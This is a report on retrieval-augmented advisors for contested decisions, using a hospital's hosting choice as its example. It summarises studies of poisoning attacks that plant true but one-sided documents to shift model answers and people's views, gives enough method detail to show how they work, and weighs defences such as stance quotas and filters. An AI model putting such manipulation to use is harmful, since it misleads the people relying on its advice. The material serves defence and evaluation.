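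*FlippedRAG* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied an attack on systems that answer contested questions, such as whether schools should use corporal punishment. The attacker could not see the search software, the model or its instructions, and could only put questions to the system and alter between three and ten documents on a topic. The researchers tested the attack on 30 topics from the ProCon website, using a system that gave three documents at a time to one of three older open models.

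The paper's abstract reports an average 50% directional shift in the answers, but the detailed results support a narrower claim. An answer counted as manipulated if it moved at all towards the attacker's side, even from opposed to neutral. Between 30% and 57% of answers met this definition, depending on the model, the search software and the direction of the attack. On a scale from 0 (opposed) to 2 (in favour), answers moved by about 0.46 on average, equivalent to a little under half of them moving one step. When the researchers asked the same questions twice with untouched documents, 7% to 10% of answers met the same definition, so chance explains only a small part of the effect.

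Managers rarely ask only one question about a decision. *Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by many of the same researchers, tested whether altering a few documents could shift the answers to many related questions. The researchers had GPT-4o write 40 questions on each topic, removed near-duplicates, and altered the five documents on the chosen side that matched the questions least well. The answers of two small models changed by about 0.49 on the same scale from 0 to 2. This measure counts changes in either direction, though, and answers based on the untouched documents also changed by about 0.24. Subtracting that leaves about 0.25, which is a fairly modest effect on each answer, but five documents produced it across dozens of questions.

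Some attackers might use only true statements. *Epistemic Bias Injection* (Wu and Saxena, 2025) tested this with 452 open-ended questions and 4,662 Wikipedia pages. A language model wrote factually correct passages that argued one side of each question. The retrieval system passed five documents to the answering model. A single planted passage almost always took one of the five places, and five planted passages took more than 90% of them. The share of places held by relevant Wikipedia pages fell from 64% to 6% or 7%.

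Wu and Saxena measured each passage's lean with a polarisation score:

score(d) = u · E(d)

E(d) is a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning, and u is the direction along which passages on that question differ most. The score is the passage's position along that direction. It measures stance only if passages differ mainly in which side they take. That may not be true for the hosting question, where some documents are about cost and others about security. For passages on 50 of the questions, the scores agreed well with GPT-5.2's ratings of how strongly each passage supported or opposed the proposal (rank correlation 0.896).

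Five planted passages moved GPT-4.1's answers by 115% of their usual distance from neutral in one direction and 185% in the other. The answers of two smaller models moved by similar amounts, even though all three models had instructions to think critically.

### What they do to people

A biased answer does little harm if readers discount it. Chen and colleagues tested whether they do in a study of 54 people. Half used a question-answering service with unaltered documents, and half used the same service with altered ones. Afterwards, everyone rated their view on three topics from 1 (opposed) to 7 (in favour).

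| Topic | Side the altered documents took | Average view, untouched documents | Average view, altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified organisms | In favour | 4.88 | 5.55 |
| Corporate income tax | Against | 3.59 | 2.70 |
| Medical aid in dying | Against | 4.70 | 2.66 |

The differences average 1.2 points, or 20% of the six-point range. This is probably the source of the 20% shift in users' views that the abstract reports. All three differences were statistically significant, but they varied from 11% to 34% of the range, and medical aid in dying accounts for more than half of the total.

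Gong and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 54 college students, again in two groups of 27. Each student asked the service three rounds of questions on each of two topics and then gave an opinion, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The average opinion on whether people should become vegetarian was 0.45 with untouched documents and 0.61 with documents altered to support vegetarianism. The average on whether humans should colonise space was 0.76 with untouched documents and 0.59 with documents altered to oppose colonisation.

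Both experiments compared two small groups and did not measure how each person's view changed, so some of the difference may reflect who was in each group. They also recorded opinions right after people used the service, and a board member who has read other papers and argued with colleagues for a month may be harder to persuade. But the participants were forming their own opinions on familiar public controversies, and people probably defer more to an advisor on a technical question such as hosting.

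*The Illusion of Choice* (Choi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used invented decisions with known right answers, which made the harm directly measurable. Manipulation reduced the accuracy of people's decisions by up to 50 percentage points, and the accuracy of AI agents deciding on someone's behalf by up to 28 points. The manipulated system combined planted sources with standing instructions to reframe the evidence, so documents alone might do less damage. The hospital should therefore guard the advisor's instructions as carefully as its documents.

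People were also poor at noticing manipulation. Even after being told that manipulation was possible, only 60% of those who had used the manipulated system recognised it. People's false-positive rate was 30%, compared with 48% for agents. But *The Illusion of Choice* reports that 93% of agents corrected their initial decisions when new evidence arrived, compared with 40% of people. If board members behave similarly, a correction may not change their decision once they have made up their minds.

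### True documents that favour one side

The experiment by Yang and colleagues probably comes closest to what an institution would face, because it added only true documents and tested recent models. They asked 210 questions, five on each of 42 contested topics, using a store of about 52,000 documents. For each topic they added two, four, five or seven short documents, all taking the same side. A language model wrote these from sources on ProCon. Two people checked 252 of the 588 documents and, after resolving disagreements, judged that the sources supported every checkable claim in them.

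On the stance score, which runs from −1 (all answers against) to +1 (all in favour), 120 answers in favour, 48 neutral and 42 against would give (120 − 42) / 210 = +0.37. Here are the scores for Claude Opus 4.8, with no defence in place:

| Documents added per topic | Average share of the topic's documents | Score when all were in favour | Score when all were against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
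| 4 | 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 5 | 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 7 | 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

The 95% intervals for all eight scores exclude 0. But the model's score was already +0.043 in a comparison with no added documents, so two favourable documents per topic may have raised it by only about 0.07. The effect of seven documents is much clearer. With seven, the scores of four other models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, Kimi K2.6 and Llama 4 Maverick) ranged from +0.318 to +0.495 when the documents were in favour and from −0.095 to −0.424 when they were against.

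The shares in the table have a narrow denominator. For each topic,

share = documents added / (documents added + ProCon documents already on that topic)

and the researchers averaged this over the 42 topics. The calculation leaves out neutral encyclopaedia articles and everything in the store on other subjects. As a share of the whole store, the 294 documents behind the bottom row come to less than 0.6%. Yet they filled an average of 1.7 of the five places in front of the model when they were in favour, and 1.4 when they were against.

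A hospital with 50,000 files could therefore badly misjudge its risk if it went by the size of its store. If only 30 of those files discuss where to host systems, seven new ones would make up 19% of the documents on that subject.

These models had to answer only from the retrieved documents. Those documents might sway an advisor less if it were allowed to draw on general knowledge or to reply that it found only one side of the argument.

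### Balancing the retrieved set

Yang and colleagues also tested a defence that limits how many places each side can take. It works in four steps:

1. The search ranks 50 documents, and a small classifier labels the top 20 as for, against or neutral on the question.
2. The software picks the two highest-ranked documents in favour, the two highest-ranked against and the highest-ranked neutral one.
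3. If it can't fill a place from the top 20, it looks further down, as far as rank 50.
4. If places are still empty, it fills them with the highest-ranked documents left, whatever their side.

The full method adds an instruction to the prompt. It warns the model that the documents may be unbalanced and tells it to weigh the strongest evidence on each side. The researchers tested the quota and the instruction separately and together. With seven documents added per topic, the stance scores were:

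| Defence | Documents in favour | Documents against |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Instruction only | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Quota only | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Both | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The quota accounted for most of the effect. An instruction can't supply arguments that the search left out, and the warning in Usman's experiments did not reliably help. The instruction was more useful when the model had both sides to compare.

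The quota works by keeping places for documents on both sides, not by removing planted ones. When the planted documents were in favour, an average of 1.2 out of five still reached the model. A common alternative, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), picks documents that differ from one another in content, but such documents can all argue for the same side. MMR let through slightly fewer planted documents than the quota, but when those documents were against, the score was −0.148 with MMR and +0.038 with the quota. When they were in favour, the two methods did not differ clearly.

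The side effects seem small. With no planted documents, GPT-5.4 rated coverage of relevant arguments at 4.5 out of 5 with the full method and 4.0 without it, and its accuracy ratings hardly changed. Two human raters also preferred the coverage with the full method, by a smaller margin. Labelling 20 documents added about 1.5% to answer time on a graphics processor, or 16% on an ordinary processor.

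The classifier is a weak point because it can mistake a document's stance. On the study's question about electronic voting machines, two planted documents supported the machines by attacking online voting, and the classifier took their negative tone for opposition to the machines. They filled both places reserved for the "against" side, so the model received four documents in favour, one neutral and none against. The defence had increased the number of planted documents reaching the model from three to four. The hospital could run into the same problem with a white paper that argues for two suppliers mainly by describing the failures of in-house data centres.

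The classifier mislabelled at least one of the five chosen documents for between 23% and 31% of questions. With the full method, the answers to those questions did not clearly lean further to one side than the other answers, so occasional errors may be tolerable.

A quota also can't be filled if the documents don't exist. ProCon collects arguments on both sides, so the software failed to fill its quota in only 10 of 420 cases, all for lack of a neutral document. The hospital may have no documents in favour of C. It also has three options, so a comparable rule would need seven documents, two for each option and one neutral. Yang and colleagues did not test such a rule. Even balanced sets moved some of Usman's models away from their no-document baselines, so balance doesn't guarantee that the documents have no influence.

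### Why a score near zero does not prove fairness

Suppose the hospital puts two questions to its advisor. On whether to split its systems between two suppliers, the advisor says yes and leaves out the extra engineers this would require. On whether to move its backups to the cloud, it says no and leaves out the cost of keeping them on site. The stance score is

(+1 − 1) / 2 = 0

An advisor that presented both sides of each question evenly would also score (0 + 0) / 2 = 0. The average can also be zero for a single question, if two departments ask about hosting on different days and receive opposite one-sided answers. Each department has still read only one of those answers.

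Yang and colleagues also note that an interval that includes 0 doesn't prove that the bias is 0. With both defences in place, the intervals in the table above reach about 0.1 on one side of 0 and 0.05 to 0.07 on the other, so a small bias could remain.

Staff should therefore report how many answers were in favour, neutral and against, as well as the average. They could also average the scores without their signs, which gives 1 for the advisor with two opposite answers and 0 for the neutral one. A high value doesn't show that the answers are unfair, since the evidence may justify a firm recommendation. Someone has to read a sample of the answers and check whether each one deals with the best argument against it.

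### When the evidence really is lopsided

Quotas can create false balance. Suppose 18 of the 20 most relevant documents are careful reports of in-house hosting going wrong at hospitals with small engineering teams, and the other two are enthusiastic blog posts. A quota would give the blog posts as many places as the reports, and the board might conclude that experts are evenly divided. If there were only one blog post, the software would search as far as rank 50 for another.

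This is a serious concern, because a single dissenting argument greatly shifted some of the models that Triedman and Shmatikov tested. Yang and colleagues' results can't resolve it, because their study treats a score closer to 0 as an improvement. Their ProCon documents were also split almost evenly overall, with 738 in favour and 740 against, so they were a poor test of how a quota affects lopsided evidence.

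The best reply is that the number of documents is a poor measure of the evidence. The 18 reports might all come from one consultancy or describe the same three hospitals. A quota also controls only what the model reads. A model given two careful reports and two blog posts can still conclude that the posts are weak, but it can't assess an argument that isn't retrieved.

This reply works better when people disagree over priorities than when a record settles the matter. Each side of a disagreement over priorities has a claim to be heard, however little it has published. But if the outage logs show four failures last year, there is no second side to represent, and the advisor shouldn't look for two documents that suggest otherwise. The hospital should therefore apply a quota only to contested decisions, not to questions of fact.

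Even then, the advisor's instructions should disclose the quota. They could also explain that equal numbers of documents don't mean equally strong evidence, and staff could record how many documents the search found on each side before balancing. Such warnings had little effect in other experiments, so the hospital should test this one. It could give the advisor two strong reports on one side and two deliberately weak ones on the other, then check whether the advisor still treats the question as evenly matched.

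### Defences that look for something wrong

Most other defences try to identify bad documents. They work differently when every planted statement is true:

| Defence | What it relies on | If every planted statement is true |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Claims that a reference source contradicts | Fails |
| Filters for odd documents | Strange wording, or content unlike the rest | Mostly fails |
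| Filter for extreme positions | Close match to the question and a strong lean | Helps, but may remove honest documents |
| Answering from each document separately | Bad documents being outvoted | Helps a little |
| Adding independent sources | Other documents competing for places | Should help if the sources really are independent |
| Control over who may add documents | Knowing where each document came from | Can help, but not if one side simply publishes more |

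Fact-checking may even favour the attacker. Wu and Saxena ran the automatic fact-checker WikiCheck on planted and ordinary passages. It had too little information to judge roughly 70% of the sentences in both. Of the sentences it could judge, it supported 73% to 79% in planted passages and 63% in ordinary ones. A filter that discarded the least supported passages would therefore have tended to discard ordinary ones first. WikiCheck judges each sentence out of context and makes mistakes. A better tool would make fewer, but it would still be right to accept true statements in planted passages.

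Filters for odd documents catch crude attacks well. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a spam filter at one setting flagged 98% of PoisonedRAG's documents and 7% of untouched ones. But it flagged only 25% of the documents from the team's own attack, and a competently written white paper contains nothing odd to flag. Yang and colleagues add that one-sided documents can cover the same subject as the rest of the store, so software that groups documents by meaning may not separate them. A related defence, GRADA, favours documents that resemble many others over isolated ones. At the hospital, this could promote the consultancy's 18 similar reports and demote the only memo from an engineer who has run a data centre.

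Wu and Saxena designed a filter called BiasDef to catch true but one-sided passages. It removes passages that match the question unusually closely and fall towards one end of the polarisation scale. In tests with five planted passages, it cut their share of the passages given to the model from more than 90% to 19%, and it kept them out completely for over 70% of questions. Without the filter, attacks moved one model's answers by 125% or 203% of their usual distance from neutral, depending on the direction of the attack. BiasDef reduced these shifts to 28% and 12%, respectively.

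These results probably overstate how well the filter works, because the researchers measured its success with the same score it uses to choose what to remove. It also removed some useful material. With no attack, the share of places that went to relevant pages fell from 64% to 56%. The filter can't distinguish a planted passage from an honest document that answers the question directly and takes a clear position, which may be the document the board most needs. Planted passages that were less extreme or matched the question less closely got past the filter more often. When the researchers planted five passages, about 60% to 67% of these got through, compared with about 20% of the others.

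A defence called RobustRAG has the model answer from each document separately, then builds a final answer from the keywords that most of those answers share. Chen and colleagues report that in earlier experiments it held attacks on factual questions to a success rate of about 5% or less. Against their own attack on contested questions, it reduced success rates from 63% to 40% in one test and from 53% to 47% in another. Elsewhere the paper gives 53% instead of 63% for what appears to be the same test, so the benefit may be smaller. The researchers suggest that the defence is weaker on contested questions because a false answer is usually one specific claim that other documents can outvote, whereas an opinion affects the wording of a whole document. Voting also can't help if most of the retrieved documents lean the same way, because it reproduces the majority view.

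Adding sources gives planted documents more competition. In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested 432 combinations of search method, document store and model against planted false answers. Adding a second, clean database lowered the planted passage's ranking by about 1.7 places. Planting passages in both databases cancelled nearly all of that benefit. But the second database only duplicated the genuine documents in the first, so the experiment doesn't show what a different source would contribute.

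When documents are true but one-sided, adding a source helps only if its authors have different interests. A trade magazine that reprints suppliers' press releases would make the problem worse, because models give extra weight to repeated text. The hospital would gain more from another hospital's incident reports or an engineering association that sells nothing.

### Controlling who may add documents

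In all of these experiments, the attacker or the researchers could already add or alter documents, so the results don't measure how much harm an institution would prevent by making that difficult. Access control is still an obvious place to start, and it is more practical for a private store than for the open web, where anyone can publish. Outsiders who can't question the advisor will also find it harder to learn which documents its search ranks highly. The attack by Chen and colleagues depended on knowing this.

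Carolina Guide, the student assistant described earlier, gives each university department ownership of its own documents. The hospital could do the same and record who wrote each document, who paid for it, who added it and when. For a decision as large as hosting, a second person from a department with no stake in the outcome should approve new documents. Bidders' material could go into a separate collection, which the advisor searches for facts about a bid, such as prices and notice periods, but not for general arguments about hosting. Banning such material entirely would be a mistake, since suppliers often know their own products best.

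These safeguards don't stop a head of IT who is authorised to add documents and sincerely believes the dozen new reports are balanced. They also don't help when one side has published far more than the other. In that case, the hospital could ask someone to write the best honest case for C, using the hospital's own logs and staffing figures. That document would also be one-sided and added to influence the advisor, so the hospital should label it with who commissioned it and why.

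Staff should also keep dated copies of the store to check whether recent additions have changed the advice. Suppose the advisor recommends B in 16 of 20 runs with the current store, but in 9 of 20 with a copy made before the hospital announced the contract. The current store has 11 new documents about hosting, eight of them from the same consultancy. Staff can remove those eight and run the question again with the same model and instructions. If B falls back to about 9 runs in 20, the consultancy's documents probably caused the change, and the board can decide how much they should count.

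## Choosing whether the advisor hedges, recommends or sets out options

Once the hospital has tested its advisor and guarded the document store, it still has to decide what kind of answer it wants. Given the same five passages, the advisor could decline to take sides, recommend an option, recommend one on stated conditions, or describe the options and leave the choice to the board. If the standing instructions don't specify which kind of answer to give, the advisor will default to the behavior its developer trained into the model.

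### Four answers to the hosting question

With invented facts, the board might read something like this under each policy:

| Policy | Answer |
|---|---|
| Stay neutral | Hospitals disagree about hosting. One supplier is simpler, two can be more resilient, and in-house hosting gives more control. The right choice depends on your circumstances. |
| Recommend one option | Split the systems between two suppliers, so that one supplier's failure cannot stop both booking and records. |
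| Recommend conditionally | Split the systems between two suppliers, unless saving money matters more to you than avoiding outages or you cannot hire two more engineers. In either case, use one supplier. |
| Set out options | One supplier costs least but has had four long outages in three years. Two suppliers would probably halve that number and would need two more engineers. In-house hosting costs most and keeps the data under your own staff's control. You could also move only the records system now and decide on the rest next year. |

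Neutrality makes most sense when one advisor serves many institutions. If 500 hospitals use the same model and its answers slightly favor two suppliers, it could shift a whole health system toward them without any single board noticing. But the neutral answer in the table gives the board no new information, so the board will still have to decide and may defer to the most confident person in the room.

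A plain recommendation is the easiest answer to argue with, because a board member who thinks B is a mistake knows exactly what to attack. It also gives a board with six other items on its agenda something it can use. But the advisor has to weigh resilience against cost and control to reach B, and the board doesn't see those weights. If they happen to match the operations director's, the recommendation favours the director's position over the data-protection lead's before the board has discussed either.

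A conditional recommendation states the priorities it depends on, so two people who disagree about them can both use it. Its weakness is that the advisor chooses which conditions to mention. Listing ten conditions is a longer way of hedging, and a condition such as "if circumstances permit" is useless because nobody can tell whether it holds.

Setting out the options leaves the choice with the people responsible for it, and may show them an option they had missed, such as moving only the records system. It also leaves the most work to these people, who have the least time for it. The advisor can still influence their choice by selecting which facts to give for each option. A board that asked for help because it couldn't decide may still be unable to.

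### Whether an adviser can avoid value judgments

Both neutrality and setting out options assume that an adviser can report facts and leave the values to someone else. Richard Rudner attacked this assumption in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). The argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
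3. To accept one, a scientist therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a value judgment.
5. So scientists make value judgments as part of their work.

In Rudner's examples, we should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

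Some simple decision theory illustrates the fourth step. Suppose the hospital is considering the claim that a second supplier would prevent most long outages. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, F the cost of acting on it if it is false, and M the cost of ignoring it if it is true. Acting has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × F < p × M, which means p > F / (F + M)

If a pointless migration would cost £3 million and the avoidable outages £1 million, the hospital should act only if p, the probability that a second supplier would prevent most long outages, is above 0.75. If the outages would cost £9 million, anything above 0.25 is enough. An advisor that flatly states that a second supplier would prevent most long outages has in effect assumed some such threshold before anyone has weighed resilience against control.

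Richard Jeffrey rejected the first premise in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and needn't accept or reject them. People use the same hypothesis in many decisions, and a mistake does more harm in some than in others, so no single standard of acceptance could suit them all. The hospital might rely on the claim about outages both when it moves its intensive-care records and when it moves its canteen menus. If an adviser reports that p is 0.6, the board can use that figure for both decisions and supply F and M for each.

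Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.6 has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 0.6. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of confidence in a hypothesis is different from accepting a further claim about its probability. That seems logically right, but it doesn't explain how the scientist arrived at 0.6.

Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) argues that scientists make uncertain choices long before they reach a final probability, and that errors in those choices can also hurt people. In one of its cases, pathologists evaluated the same rat liver slides three times in research on the toxic pollutant dioxin, and counted different numbers of tumours. Counting borderline slides as tumours could lead to needless regulation, but leaving them out could mean missing a real danger. A regulator who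 reads only the final probability can't see which risk the pathologist took.

The hospital's outage logs have the same problem. If booking slows down for eleven minutes, someone has to decide whether to count that as an outage, and A's record depends on that decision. A RAG advisor adds another such choice, because its estimate also depends on which five passages the search returned.

In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argued that values may help settle how much evidence is enough but must not take the place of evidence. By that standard, the hospital may demand unusually strong evidence before it trusts a new supplier with intensive-care records, but it must not treat its dislike of the supplier as evidence that the supplier is unreliable.

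Gregor Betz defended value-free advice in *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013), arguing that advisors can hedge their claims until nobody could reasonably doubt them. The advisor might report, for example, that p is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8. Whether this helps the board decide depends on what outages would cost. If they would cost £9 million, the threshold is 0.25 and the whole range lies above it, so the board can act. If they would cost £1 million, the threshold is 0.75, which falls inside the range, so the board still can't tell whether to act.

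Jeffrey's division of labour still seems the better starting point for the hospital, because it leaves the largest value judgments to the board, such as how bad an outage would be and how much control matters. Douglas gives good reason to doubt that the rest of the advisor's work is neutral, so an advisor that calls its page neutral claims too much, even if it recommends nothing.

### Narrowing or widening the choice

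In *The Honest Broker* (2007), a book about science in politics, Roger Pielke Jr. distinguished two roles for experts. An issue advocate tries to narrow the decision-maker's choice to a preferred option, while an honest broker tries to widen the choice or at least make it clearer. When a visitor asks where to eat, the advocate names a restaurant and the broker hands over a guide to all of them. Pielke regarded both roles as legitimate, but objected to "stealth" advocacy, in which an expert claims to report only the science while steering people towards a policy.

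An advisor can favour one side by leaving out an option, even if nobody intends it. The hospital's page might describe A, B and C at equal length but never mention that the group could renew its current contract for a year. If a quick decision suits one of the bidders, that omission helps that bidder more than a favourable adjective would. Asking the advisor to look for options outside the original question is an easy way to reduce this risk.

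An advisor can usefully set out only so many options, though. A guide to forty hosting arrangements is too long to be useful, and whoever cuts it to four decides which options the reader sees. Pielke suggested that groups of experts with different views are better suited to honest brokering than individuals. A single model is a poor substitute for such a group, and so are three models with the same leanings.

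### What developers and the US government ask for

In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on political questions and not to volunteer political opinions, much as most professionals behave with the public. It also wants Claude to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to give the best case for most viewpoints on request. Businesses that deploy Claude can generally change these defaults. Anthropic warns against treating an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, which counts against hedging every answer.

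OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) that it had reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. Two of them bear on contested decisions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In an earlier version, OpenAI asked its models to help users make their own best decisions and to avoid steering them with an agenda. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the texts and judged the new one philosophically and practically similar to the old, but complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult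 cases. If so, those examples give little guidance on contested decisions, which are difficult almost by definition.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be nonpartisan, and developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into their answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write these principles into their contracts. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its work on political neutrality while the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI".

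None of this stops a hospital's advisor from recommending a supplier. The executive order covers federal purchases and concerns ideology, and a preference for two cloud companies is not really ideological. If a federal hospital asked for a recommendation, the exception for judgments that users request would presumably apply. The principle on uncertainty is more relevant, because documents about hosting are often incomplete and contradictory.

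A hospital also learns little from tests of political neutrality. Anthropic tested models on prompts covering hundreds of political stances and rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 as more even-handed than GPT-5 and Llama 4. A model could do well on such a test and still favor its developer's products. The hospital should write its own policy into the standing instructions instead of relying on a developer's general commitment to balance.

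### When models hedge and when they commit

Models often hedge on the wrong questions, whatever developers intend. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 queries with about nine Google results each. Trained annotators labelled how each query's results related to one another, and the researchers specified a suitable response to each kind of relationship. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash gave such a response when it reasoned before answering. The hospital examples are invented.

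| How the documents relate | Suitable response | Hospital example | Plain prompt | Model first names the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | Answer directly | Two files give the same notice period | 78.4% | 74.7% |
| They cover different parts of the answer | Combine them | One report covers booking, another imaging | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Some are out of date or wrong | Use the current, reliable ones | An old price list contradicts the new one | 74.2% | 75.8% |
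| They express conflicting opinions or findings | Describe the disagreement neutrally | Engineers disagree about in-house hosting | 36.2% | 73.3% |

With the plain prompt, the model did worst on questions where opinions conflict, which are the kind a contested decision raises. In the 40 unsuitable answers that Cattan and colleagues read, the model tended to respond to conflicting opinions by giving only one view, or by giving several but heavily favouring one. When the sources agreed, it often expressed uncertainty that they did not justify.

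Having the model name the type of conflict before answering roughly doubled its success on conflicting opinions. Telling it the correct type raised its success rate to 87.9%. The hospital's staff can often tell the model the type, because they have already sorted their questions by what would settle them, and an instruction such as "this is a contested decision" is easy to add.

A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded the answers, though its grades matched human ones on 89 of 100 examples. A more important limitation is that the researchers decided in advance that a neutral summary is the suitable response to conflicting opinions. The experiment can show how often the model followed that policy, but not whether a neutral summary would serve a board better than a conditional recommendation.

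The same habit appears in personal advice. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared advice from four low-cost models with the most popular human replies to 11,565 posts on a relationship-advice forum. It used a "leave ratio" from 0 to 1, which rises as advice contains more language about leaving a partner and less about staying. On 153 posts where at least 70% of the human comments favoured leaving, many of them about abuse or infidelity, the top human replies scored 0.87 and the models scored between 0.34 and 0.57.

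Part of that gap comes from the design, because van Nuenen chose the 153 posts for their high human scores. The forum is also an extreme standard, since its users vote for blunt replies and nobody knows whether leaving was the right advice. A fairer test uses the 891 posts that all four models classified as involving harm, where the ratios were 0.64 for people and 0.39 for models. That gap of 0.25 compares with about 0.28 over all the posts, so the models' advice was only slightly closer to the human advice when they had classified the situation as harmful.

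This habit is partly stylistic, and instructions can change it. When van Nuenen told the models to reply as a member of the forum would, the gap in hedging shrank by 48% and the gap in recommendations to leave by 38%. A hospital that finds its advisor evasive can therefore ask for a clearer answer, but that answer won't be based on any more evidence.

Asking for a clear answer can also remove caution that the board needs. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models statistics that did not establish a cause. In one scenario, companies that had adopted AI had 15% lower labour costs on average, which might only reflect their size or industry. Okumura asked for either an academic examination of the data or management advice, and counted an answer as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation. In a second round, the models gave advice, and Okumura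 then asked them in one sentence to reconsider it "from the perspective of causal relationships".

| Model | Academic question | Request for advice | Second round, after reconsidering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

The academic question also included an instruction to consider causal relationships, which makes the contrast less surprising. In both columns with high figures, the models had just been asked for what Okumura was measuring. The experiment does show that these models could spot the problem but rarely mentioned it unless asked.

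The kind of advice requested also seemed to affect how cautious the answers were. One scenario ended by asking how the company should judge the matter, and 34 of 40 answers were cautious. The other five asked for help with proposing, introducing or explaining a course of action, and only 1 of 200 answers was cautious. This comparison is only suggestive, because Okumura grouped the scenarios after seeing the results and one group contains a single scenario. Still, the chief information officer has reason to ask "How should we judge the case for two suppliers?" before asking how to present it. The officer can also take a few seconds to ask what else could explain the evidence. If hospitals with two suppliers have fewer outages, for example, the reason may be that they have more engineers.

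A model may mention conflicting evidence without taking it into account in its advice. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran four-turn conversations on health, finance, technical safety and the environment, mixing misleading documents with ordinary ones. They asked the model to reconcile the conflict in the third turn and to make a recommendation in the fourth. Human raters judged whether the advice was dangerous. For each of the four small open models in the main experiment, the rate of dangerous advice differed by at most 2.2 percentage points between conversations where the model had acknowledged the conflict and those where it had not.

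Yu and colleagues describe their study as a qualitative diagnosis. They wrote only six scenarios, and their automatic judges greatly exaggerated the danger, so the human ratings deserve more weight. In those ratings, allowing one model to express uncertainty cut its dangerous advice from 15% to 8%. The same instruction appeared to make another model worse in the automatic ratings. The study's questions also had safe and unsafe answers, which the hosting question lacks. But the hospital could easily get a page with the same pattern, which begins "sources disagree about staffing" and then recommends B as if they agreed. Staff can remove the dissenting passages and run the question again. If neither the recommendation nor its conditions change, the disagreement probably played no part in the advice.

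### Working out a conditional recommendation

A conditional recommendation is most useful when it gives the point at which the advice changes. Suppose the hospital's staff score A and B from 0 to 10 on two criteria, with a higher cost score meaning a cheaper option. (The public-sector guide described earlier keeps cost out of the weighted sum, but including it here keeps the arithmetic short.)

| Option | Cost | Resilience |
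|---|---|---|
| A: one supplier | 8 | 4 |
| B: two suppliers | 5 | 8 |

If cost carries a weight of w, resilience carries 1 − w, and the totals are

A = 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w

B = 5w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 3w

A wins when 4 + 4w is greater than 8 − 3w, where w is the weight on cost. That requires w to be above 4/7, or about 57%. With equal weights, B wins 6.5 to 6. The score gaps give the same threshold more quickly. A leads by 3 points on cost and B leads by 4 on resilience, so they tie when the weight on cost is 4 / (3 + 4).

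Few board members know what weight they give to cost, so staff should put the result in terms they can judge. Suppose the 3 points of cost represent £600,000 a year and the 4 points of resilience represent eight fewer hours of outage a year. A board member should then choose B if they think avoiding an hour of outage is worth £75,000, and A if they don't.

The switching weight is only as good as the scores, and the scores come from documents. If different documents had led staff to give B a lower or higher score for resilience, the advice would change at a different point:

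| B's score for resilience | A wins if cost carries more than |
|---|---|
| 6 | 40% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 8 | 57% |
| 9 | 63% |

A board that gives cost a weight of 45% should choose B if B scores 7 or more, and A if B scores 6. Its members may think they disagree about priorities when they need better evidence about outages.

In-house hosting can enter the same calculation. Suppose C scores 3 on both cost and resilience. It is worse than A and B on each, so no weighting of these two criteria could make it win. Now add control over data, with scores of 0 for A, 3 for B and 10 for C, and keep the weights for cost and resilience equal to each other. If control carries a weight of c, then

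B = 6.5(1 − c) + 3c = 6.5 − 3.5c

C = 3(1 − c) + 10c = 3 + 7c

In-house hosting (C) overtakes two suppliers (B) when the weight on control (c) is more than one third. The advisor could therefore recommend two suppliers, but add that a single supplier would be better if the board wouldn't pay £75,000 to avoid an hour of outage, and that in-house hosting would be better if the board gives control more than a third of the weight. The board can then discuss the priority behind each condition.

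### A rule for choosing the response

No study has tested a rule for choosing between these policies. The following one is an inference from the evidence on documents, hedging and priorities:

1. If the choice of documents alone changes the recommended option, set out the options.
2. If the recommendation survives different documents but a named priority would change it, recommend conditionally and say where it changes.
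3. If it survives both different documents and every reasonable set of priorities, recommend the option plainly.

The check on documents comes first because a switching weight means little while the scores behind it are unstable. "Different documents" should mean sets that a fair search could have returned. Staff might build ten balanced sets from different files and require the advisor to recommend the same option in at least nine, though that cut-off is arbitrary. One-sided sets help show how easily the advisor moves, but they are too harsh a standard here because only an advisor that made little use of its documents would be sure to pass.

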